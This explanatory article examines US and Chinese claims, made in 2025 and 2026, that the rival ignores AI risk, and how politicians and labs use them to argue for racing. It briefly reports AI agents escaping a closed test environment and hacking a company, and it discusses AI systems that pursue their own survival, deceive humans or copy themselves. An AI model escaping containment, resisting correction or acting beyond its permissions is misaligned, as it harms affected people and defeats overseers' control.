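# Claims that rival states ignore AI risk, and their use as a reason to race

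## What does it mean to say that the other side ignores AI risk?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and in each country opponents of slowing that work down point to the other. In the United States, they argue that Chinese leaders do not share the fear of AI, or would press on despite it, so American caution would only give China the lead. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said in mid-September 2026 that if "we just pause all development, they will race ahead." "It's pretty clear they're not ..." he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

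He was answering a proposal from inside the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI made similar calls. Trump replied on the Monday that AI destroying humanity was a "hoax", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Sacks was milder and said he thought the fears were overblown and the risks manageable. He predicted how China would act but didn't say why, so listeners infer different reasons.

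### The danger and the rivalry

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes deaths or disruption on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of control. Misuse would include terrorists using a model to help with a biological weapon. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described one way this could happen to a US Senate committee in 2023, in testimony quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). A system whose goal implies keeping itself running has, in effect, a goal of survival. If the goal is also badly specified and the system is powerful enough, the consequences could be severe, and people may get only a few chances to set it right.

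Amodei gives a more concrete example. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment and hacked a private company. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither government can claim that the subject is new to it. Both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries, and it mentions intentional misuse and unintended problems of control.

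A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI build them. In China, the developers are the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. Most of the Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. These models trail the best American ones by about six months according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and by six to nine months according to The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

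*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" alongside Amodei's worry that too much restraint would let China close the gap. Amodei wants Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports his warning that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent goes further, arguing that if China reached superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, it could knock out American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States subservient for good. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept.

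The American debate over whether to slow AI development can look from Beijing like a disagreement about how to contain Chinese AI. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that both sides share that goal, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

### Four claims in one sentence

The *belief claim* is that the rival does not think AI could cause a catastrophe. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts Silicon Valley engineers, who worry about a system that nobody can stop, with Beijing, which could respond by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. That is confidence in the state's power over machines, and it has no bearing on whether a terrorist could misuse one. In *China is scared of AI*, the analyst Kyle Chan writes that Chinese companies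 and policymakers do expect AI to begin improving itself rapidly, but think this is a long way off. These beliefs are separate, and different evidence would weaken each. An accident in China would count against the belief that the state could stop AI, while a sudden jump in capability would count against the belief that rapid self-improvement is far off.

Good evidence of what officials believe would be what they write for their own bureaucracy, the research they fund and the hazards their technical committees plan for. Speeches to foreigners prove little, because governments can make them without committing to anything. Wasil and Durgin found Chinese scientists discussing intelligence explosions and machines that defend a "right to survive", so at least some people in China think about such risks. But Wasil and Durgin had searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, so their collection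 cannot show how common the view is.

A government may also have no settled belief about AI risk. Sheehan asked people involved in a 2025 Chinese risk framework what its new passages on safety meant. They said the issue was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it, he recounted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

The *priority claim* is that the rival sees the risk but ranks it below growth, power or winning. Chan's account supports something close to this. He writes that Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. The relevant evidence is whether a government delays releases, diverts money or overrules companies to reduce the risk. A low level of voluntary testing does not necessarily show indifference. Sheehan says that Chinese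 labs test for frontier risks far less than American labs do because they already have a heavy load of government compliance work and so do not add voluntary tests. American labs have few rules to satisfy and put their effort into voluntary testing.

Chinese commentators make the priority claim about Americans. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a response to Chinese competition, meant partly to slow China's advance, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

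The *response claim* is that the rival would keep going if we slowed down. This is the claim Sacks made. It concerns an event that has not happened, so the evidence has to be indirect: what the rival's companies stand to gain, what their government has told them to do, and how far they depend on American chips and models. The rival may be willing to keep going but unable to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes what it calls the "common intuition" that China would carry on at much the same rate until it took the lead, partly because Chinese labs gain speed by following close behind American ones.

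"Slowed down" can also mean different things. Sacks spoke of pausing all development, whereas Amodei's proposal, as Kumari explains, would let model training continue and end in global coordination. Beijing's likely reaction to a one-sided American halt is poor evidence of how it would respond to an offer of mutual limits.

The *compliance claim* is that the rival would sign an agreement and then break it. How likely that is depends partly on the rival's record on earlier agreements and what it would gain by cheating, but mostly on whether inspectors could detect the cheating, which is a question about technology more than national character. Sacks did not make this claim, and people who argue as he does may not hold it. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". In the same remarks, reported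 in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said that Trump and Xi Jinping needed to "make commitments to one another". Someone convinced that Beijing would cheat would see little use in its commitments.

None of the four claims follows from another, though one may make another more likely. A government can fear AI's dangers and still refuse to slow down, as events in Beijing and Washington showed in September 2026. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported that Beijing rejected American-led pacing while releasing its own updated AI risk framework. Xi then told his hosts in Washington that AI must stay under human control, but neither government agreed to slow anything down.

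Trump's doubts about the danger of AI did not stop him from agreeing to discuss it. Within two weeks of calling the danger a hoax, he had agreed with Xi on a dialogue about "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes both, neither of which is a treaty. An agreement to talk is also weak evidence of alarm. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalls in the ChinaTalk conversation that Beijing became willing to discuss AI safety partly because it saw little downside.

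The other combinations are just as possible. A government that doesn't fear AI might still slow down because it lacks chips, or comply with a treaty because inspectors would catch it cheating. A government that does fear AI might break a treaty because it suspects the other side of cheating.

All four claims also treat "China" as if everyone there held the same view. Sheehan describes the political leadership, saying that Xi sees AI as a tool for many industries and that Chinese leaders do not read each new result as a sign that human-level AI is close. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, also speaking to Thompson, describes the companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot say that their goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people, and in his view Chinese labs think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and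 security. A lab that reasons this way is aware of the danger but expects others to do the work of addressing it. The belief claim could therefore be true of a ministry and false of a company, or the reverse, so anyone who makes it should specify whom they mean.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Much of the evidence on belief comes from Chinese texts, whose translators must choose how to render the word *anquan* (安全). It covers both safety and security, including the political security of the state, and English readers do not see the choice. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of "AI *anquan* commitments" that in essence promise to test their models for *anquan*. If the word is translated as "safety", the companies are promising to check that a model will not hurt people or get out of control, but if it is translated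 as "security", they may be promising to check that it will not hurt the state. The English version used "safety and security", which does not settle which meaning was intended.

Specialists have read the pledge both ways. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as a sign of "surprising consensus" with Western developers about preventing catastrophe. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replied by pointing to a March 2025 government standard that ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to. The standard lists 31 "main *anquan* risks", with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top. That ranking makes sense if *anquan* is translated as "security" rather than "safety".

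Translating the term only as "security" is also inadequate. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, had issued similar requirements in 2024, and Wasil and Durgin translate the corresponding heading as "main security risks". Yet the same document tells companies to treat with caution any model that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, which is a concern about loss of control however the heading is translated. The only safe way to identify a document's concerns is by the hazards it lists. Political control does come first in the standard, so Colville's findings are strong evidence about ranking, but they do not show that its drafters think the other dangers aren't real.

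Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America (not to be confused with David Sacks), often hears Western commentators say that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Party. In her column *What the West Has Not Understood About AI Safety in China*, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, she calls this claim a pretext for obstructing new American safeguards.

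### The argument in steps

Thompson often hears the reasoning in this form: America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. Spelled out so that either country could use it, with the unspoken steps put in, the argument runs:

1. The rival is indifferent to catastrophic risk. It does not believe in the danger, or ranks it too low to act on.
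2. An indifferent rival will not slow down if we do, and would not keep a promise to.
3. If the rival does not slow down, our restraint achieves nothing, because the rival will build the dangerous system anyway, or it costs us the lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger we add by hurrying.
5. So we may go faster, or take fewer precautions, than we would choose if we had no rival. This is what *racing* means.

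Step 1 rests on the belief and priority claims, and step 2 rests on the response and compliance claims. Because the claims are independent, moving from one step to the next requires separate evidence. For the same reason, proving that Chinese leaders are deeply worried does not by itself answer Sacks, who starts at step 2.

The two halves of step 3 depend on different facts. The claim that our care would be futile depends on the rival's models being about as dangerous as ours, and even then our care would remove our share of the danger. Johnson's worry about the "edge" depends on how large the lead is and how much of it a slowdown would use up.

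Step 4 usually goes unstated, and it divides people who fear AI from those who don't. In Thompson's version, the speaker has already granted that the technology may escape human control, in which case both the winner and the loser of the race could lose everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts this among the chief dangers of racing. Trump avoids this problem by denying the danger, but he can hardly fault Beijing for ignoring what he considers a hoax, so his case rests entirely on the importance of being ahead.

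The two permissions in step 5, to go faster and to take fewer precautions, are also different. Sacks asked only to go faster, and told CBS News, "I want to proceed safely." Johnson drew a wider conclusion. He said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge, then added that AI companies can regulate themselves and do not need the government to tell them to slow down.

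## Who says this in the United States, and what has it been used to excuse?

An earlier version of the argument concerned Facebook rather than AI. In notes prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, Mark Zuckerberg called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes these notes alongside many later statements about AI in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that rivalry with China has become a central American argument against regulating AI. His quotations support this, but hardly anyone he quotes says what China thinks of the danger. They talk about China's strength, its determination, or what its government would do with AI.

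### A pause refused and an order revoked, 2023 to early 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the labs carried on. That July, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI would bring "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two to three years. But he opposed a pause in American development, saying it would only "hand over its power" to "adversaries who do not share our values". His argument relies on the response claim, that adversaries would keep working if the United States paused. He criticized their values, not their understanding of the danger.

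Others gave similar warnings that year. The technology industry's leading trade group told a Senate hearing that excessive regulation would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and set the rules for AI, though he was launching his own plan to legislate on AI at the time. It is hard to tell whether these warnings changed what the labs did. The labs faced American competitors and had investors to satisfy, so they would have had reason to ignore the letter even without competition from China.

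Amodei explained his reasoning more fully in a later interview with ChinaTalk. He was worried about the fate of American laws to measure, and perhaps one day restrict, the risks of AI. Opponents of those laws said that if America slowed itself down, China would "just jump ahead", and he called that argument "absolutely correct". He said AI has so much economic and military value that it is rational for both countries to keep going, "absent very strong evidence of danger". This version of the response claim doesn't assume that China is more careless than the United States, and it allows either country to change course if the evidence changes.

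Some Americans wanted the country to race openly. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first. Most people who invoke China do so to object to a rule, but the commission was proposing a new programme.

On taking office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His administration called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, and he ordered a new AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". This is weak evidence that the argument about rival states led to the repeal, because a new president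 from the other party might well have cancelled the order anyway. Biden had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In his farewell address that month, he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and also that AI could create new threats "unless safeguards are in place".

In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people and produce propaganda, and cautioned European governments against "partnering with such regimes". These accusations concern how such regimes use AI and include none of the four claims. The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed. The speech is consistent with that decision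 but doesn't show that fear of China was the reason for it, since a government that dislikes regulation could have refused anyway.

### The fight over state laws

With no comprehensive federal law on AI, American states began writing their own, and companies began using the argument about China against those laws. In its March 2025 advice to the White House on the Action Plan, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said state laws could hinder American competitiveness and undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google, in its own advice, asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models.

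OpenAI's phrase is about China's resolve, which a government could have whether it feared AI's risks or ignored them. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies while China pressed on, and that argument doesn't depend on how seriously China takes the risks.

In its submission, Anthropic also backed American "dominance" and pointed to China's progress. But it urged federal agencies to build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system", which would mean more official scrutiny of companies like itself. Rivalry with China therefore doesn't settle how much oversight there should be. A government that fears Chinese AI has reason to find out what its own companies' models can do, if only because someone might steal them.

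Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing in May 2025 on "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, agreed that "we want to win against China". Altman, one of the witnesses, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Cruz assumed that China was racing and made no claim about its view of the risk. He also did not say how long a European-style rule would delay developers, though his argument depends on that.

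Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that without the ban America would lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, even though many senators wanted to beat China. In December Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can put pressure on states but can't repeal their laws.

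The argument has not overcome local opposition to data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, either. Trump has aimed many of his warnings about China at people who want to limit the centres' construction, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). State lawmakers have still proposed restrictions at a record pace, because voters object to the electricity and water the centres use and worry about their own bills.

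### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

These speakers propose giving up safety oversight to win the AI race, a bargain Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums up as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that it turns a policy question with several reasonable answers into a yes-or-no question about national survival, which makes leniency towards companies the patriotic choice. This discourages strict rules at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

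He does not dispute that there is a race, and he accepts national security as a goal. He asks whether dropping the rules would serve that goal, which he thinks depends on three assumptions.

The first is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, which suggests that leads erode quickly. But a gap in test scores also shrinks when both sides approach the top of the test, and it doesn't measure how many months one country is behind. A six-month lead could still matter if something decisive happened during it.

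He also disputes that regulation slows companies down much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and companies report that good governance can streamline their work. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which one review found has generally small effects on competitiveness. This is a reasonable answer to people who say that a testing or reporting requirement would mean losing the race, but a poor one to people who oppose a pause, because a six-month pause would delay companies by about six months.

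The last assumption is that moving faster adds more security than the missing safeguards take away. Abiri argues more convincingly against this one. He expects deregulation to make propaganda and cyberattacks easier at first, then to give more people the means to make biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control. An American model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen would endanger Americans even if the United States were far ahead of China. This argument should trouble anyone who accepts these dangers and still wants to race, though it will not persuade someone who thinks they are imaginary.

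Abiri is less convincing about how much the argument has achieved. Most of his evidence is statements by politicians and companies. These show that the argument is popular, but people often give a popular reason for something they already wanted to do. He calls the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws the "apotheosis" of this thinking, but the ban did not pass. He suggests that the argument survives because it suits companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

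He finds a comparable pattern in China, though he admits the evidence is more circumstantial because Beijing does not deliberate in public. In 2023 the Chinese government published draft rules for generative AI and then softened them, dropping a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. The final rules kept security assessments, the filing of algorithms with regulators, and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". Reuters reported at the time that Beijing wanted to support the technology. The episode is evidence that the government eased rules to help its industry, but not that Chinese officials excused this by saying Americans ignore the danger.

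### When the rival is another company

Companies can use the same reasoning about their rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

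Those competitors may be American, and the policy depends only on how far behind they are, not on what they believe about catastrophe. It is more honest than most political uses of the argument because it includes the condition under which the company would stop. It is also the clearest case of the reasoning affecting a safety decision, since the reasoning is now part of the commitment.

But if every lab adopted the same policy, none would pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. This would be true even if all of them feared the same disaster and knew that the others feared it too. An observer might conclude that the companies didn't care about the risk, when each was only waiting for a lead it could not get. The same could happen between two countries.

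In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the labs, including Amodei, signed a letter calling on Washington to back an international effort to pace AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, critics accused them of virtue signalling, seeking regulations that would favour their own companies, and being naive about China. The newsletter said all the criticisms had some merit. To support the charge of naivety, the critics would have to show that Beijing would refuse to take part or would cheat, because the letter asked for an international effort and not for America to stop alone.

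### Amodei's proposal

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. By September he also wanted AI development to slow down. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote in his essay of 12 September, quoted in Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026).

He set out three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, the leading labs would coordinate on safety standards, and governments would cooperate internationally. According to BusinessToday's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability and to use the time for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

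Amodei has not abandoned his view of China, although this looks like a reversal by someone who opposed a pause in 2023. Infobae's *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó que frenar* (2026) reports that his plan would protect the semiconductor supply chain to stop technology leaking to China, and would seek agreements with authoritarian powers on biological weapons and on the speed at which AI improves itself. If export controls hold China back, America would lose less of its lead by taking more time over safety, and an agreement would reduce that loss further. His estimate of the danger has changed. He now points to AI's growing ability to improve itself and to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He had said in the ChinaTalk interview that only very strong evidence of danger would change the incentives, and he seems to think that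 such evidence is starting to appear.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has been just as insistent about staying ahead. Its co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee that AI built in democracies would be better for humanity, and that America needed to deal with the technology's risks. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" and that America should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei and his opponents in Washington thus agree that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but disagree about whether America should give up some of its present lead to work on safety.

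Altman supported Dario Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. He said OpenAI would put off going public until the following year while it concentrated on safety. Musk posted "Dario is right." Chinese officials were critical.

### The replies from Washington

Scott Bessent had stated his position before Amodei's essay appeared. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he said at an event held by the right-wing news site Breitbart that if the Chinese "were to pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter." Both remarks show that Bessent himself ranks losing the race as the top risk, though neither is about how China sees the risk. When Americans say that Chinese leaders rank losing the race first, they are making the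 priority claim.

On 13 September, hours after the essay appeared, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation. "We're leading China in AI," he said, and he wanted to keep it that way. He acknowledged that the government "could put guardrails" in place, but said "very negative forces" were raising things "that won't happen". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He added that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it.

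Trump made none of the four claims in these remarks. He described China as the country that America is beating and that benefits from American doubts, but he didn't say whether Beijing worries about AI, would slow down or would keep a promise. In another post he boasted that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot". If that is true, it weakens the case for hurrying, because a country with a large lead can give up some of it without falling behind. Trump's refusal makes more sense as a result of his belief that the disasters won't happen, since someone who believes that would have no reason to slow down even if China did.

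On the same day that Trump spoke, Johnson said on CNN that there could be no moratorium because "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). This is the response claim, again with nothing about what the Chinese think of the danger. Johnson wanted to "resist Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*), though Amodei had not asked for one.

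Johnson then extended the argument from moratoriums to regulation in general. He said in Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings* that if Congress rushed through AI rules in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Such a session could produce anything from a ban on training to a duty to report accidents, and these would delay AI development by very different amounts. In an NBC interview that day, he softened his position and asked for strict regulation to keep AI from getting out of control, provided it did not smother American innovation.

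The argument is most likely to have influenced a decision in Johnson's case. As Speaker, he has great power over which bills reach the House floor, and he cited China as his reason for keeping moratorium bills off it. But he had other motives, including the president's hostility to new rules, and there is no sign that a moratorium was close to having the votes.

Bessent took a different position before the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. When a congressman asked what the administration was doing about AI safety, Bessent replied that it should not exempt the labs from liability, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the surest safeguard was to hold the creators "liable for what they build", and accused the labs of offering to slow down in exchange for a waiver. In his essay, Amodei had requested a narrower waiver,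 for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies while they worked out voluntary standards.

Holding companies liable is a safety measure, so it would be unfair to say that Bessent uses China to reject all such measures. At the hearing, he called for more open-source American models to "push back against China", and said that the big labs would stop innovation if they got to shape the regulations. He also complained that Chinese developers "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", as Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. These positions are hard to reconcile, because Chinese developers could download an open American model as easily as anyone else, and if they learn from American models, faster American progress will speed them up too.

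"It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," Bessent told the committee. His argument is about what China would do with powerful AI, and it would hold even if Chinese leaders feared losing control of it more than American leaders do.

These officials' advice to the labs seems inconsistent with their warnings about China. David Sacks said that Altman and Amodei could control the pace of AI without a regulatory framework. Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves, and Bessent later said that executives who wanted a slowdown should slow down. But if slowing down would let China win, it would do so whether Congress ordered the slowdown or the companies chose it. An official who expected America to lose its lead by slowing down would urge Anthropic and OpenAI not to. These officials cite China as their reason for opposing regulation, but at least part of their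 opposition seems to come from objecting to government interference itself.

Other Americans agreed with the labs that action was needed. Barack Obama warned that AI was moving very fast in private hands and could become dangerous, and he urged Democrats to develop plans for governing it. Bill Gates called for government regulation. Rendall and colleagues point out that only one country can win a race to superintelligence, that it may not be the United States, and that the race itself could provoke a war. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others.

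### From October to November

Bessent returned to the subject in early October, telling the news site Axios that raising alarms without offering solutions was not leadership (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). According to an Arabic account by El Balad, he called warnings of human extinction exaggerated and said that America could not let the Chinese get ahead. Trump had just rejected new federal regulation in favour of a non-binding agreement with technology companies.

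Yet in the same interview, Bessent said the United States would propose a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI emergencies (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The two governments had already discussed the risks of AI agents escaping control and of terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bessent could hardly propose such a system if he thought Beijing had no interest in the danger, so his objection to slowing down must rest on something else. The simplest reading is that he thinks losing the lead is worse than that danger.

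Scott Bessent's November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations is consistent with this. He said the two countries would use the dialogue agreed in September to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. "Our interests will not always coincide," he said in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). But the dialogue included no commitment to slow down.

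Later that month he gave a new reason for staying ahead. He told CNBC that Chinese models had spread around the world and that every AI-based attack seen today came from them. The best defence, he said, was to keep American labs at the frontier, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. His claim about the source of the attacks is wrong on the public record. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's, and in September Anthropic reported that several groups had used its Claude models for cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. His argument about defence is stronger, because a country facing attacks from capable models will want capable models to protect itself. That is a reason to give defenders good tools, but it doesn't follow that the labs must build the next generation of models as fast as they can.

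## What do Chinese officials and experts say about American calls to slow down?

Chinese critics answered Amodei's September essay with their own version of the American argument. They said American talk of danger is a way to hold China back and so gives China no reason to slow down. Diplomats, state newspapers and scientists differed widely in how strongly they made this case, and several also accepted that AI could escape human control.

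### The government

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded on Monday 14 September, two days after the essay appeared. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He was milder on Tuesday, when reporters asked him about the warnings from American researchers. He said that AI was developing so fast that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that China wanted the United Nations to take the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

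Guo's objection to alarm and confrontation on Monday is consistent with his acknowledgment on Tuesday that people could lose control of the technology. Premier Li Qiang had also warned in June of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). These remarks are only weak evidence against the belief claim, because they commit China to nothing. They don't help settle the priority claim, because Guo said that Beijing puts equal emphasis on development and security without saying which would take priority if they conflicted.

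The commerce ministry was harsher. It called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to the Global Times, as cited in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. The White House had just rejected his proposal.

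State Security Minister Chen Yixin, who heads China's main intelligence agency, was worried about the American models themselves. In an article published on 13 September, he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious potential threats to the computer systems behind China's essential services. He listed six risks, according to *China's Double Fear of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti that draws on Newsweek. He ranked political security first, because hostile forces could use models outside Chinese control to spread harmful messages. The others were attacks on infrastructure, foreign spies extracting sensitive data, limits on technology exports, challenges to public control, and the use of AI in war.

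Most of the risks on Chen Yixin's list are things that hostile people or governments might do. The list is good evidence that China's security services take the misuse of AI seriously, at least when foreigners do it, but little evidence of whether they expect an AI system to escape its makers' control. Chen also counts export restrictions as a security risk in their own right, so from his point of view American chip controls are part of the danger.

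He called for stronger AI security, not faster development, but a reader could easily use his article to argue for speed, since a country that fears foreign models will want good models of its own. Bessent argues this way about Chinese models, and neither argument depends on what the other side believes about catastrophe.

### The newspapers and the experts they quote

The Global Times is a nationalist tabloid owned by the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026), its writers said in a 13 September editorial that Amodei's essay was a "Cold War playbook" that only looked like a rational statement about safety. They objected to three of his proposals: banning sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on distillation, and tightening security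 at AI companies to prevent theft of a model's weights (the internal numbers that hold what it has learned). According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), they also objected that Amodei wants to "strangle" Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown with Beijing once the gap has widened.

The same editorial warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The writers may have borrowed the phrase to score a point, but their argument for including China works only if loss of control is a real possibility and not just a pretext.

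China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, followed on Monday. Its editorial writers said the Americans wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. They compared the proposed coordination between American labs to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, they also argued that Washington was turning to software restrictions because its chip curbs had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. But they welcomed the planned talks on AI safety and said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

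Chinese party media had mixed complaints with invitations to cooperate before Amodei's essay appeared. In June the People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Later that month People's Daily Online (2026) accused American companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry.

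People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times report, quotes experts who focused on commercial motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong incentives to make AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is. He said that a company whose product might decide the future of civilization becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for competitors to enter the industry. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic was protecting itself from Chinese open-source models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had raised a similar point in June. That month, Anthropic called for labs to slow down or pause, within days of reportedly filing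 to sell shares to the public.

Many Americans say this too. The Global Times report quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was arguing for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic.

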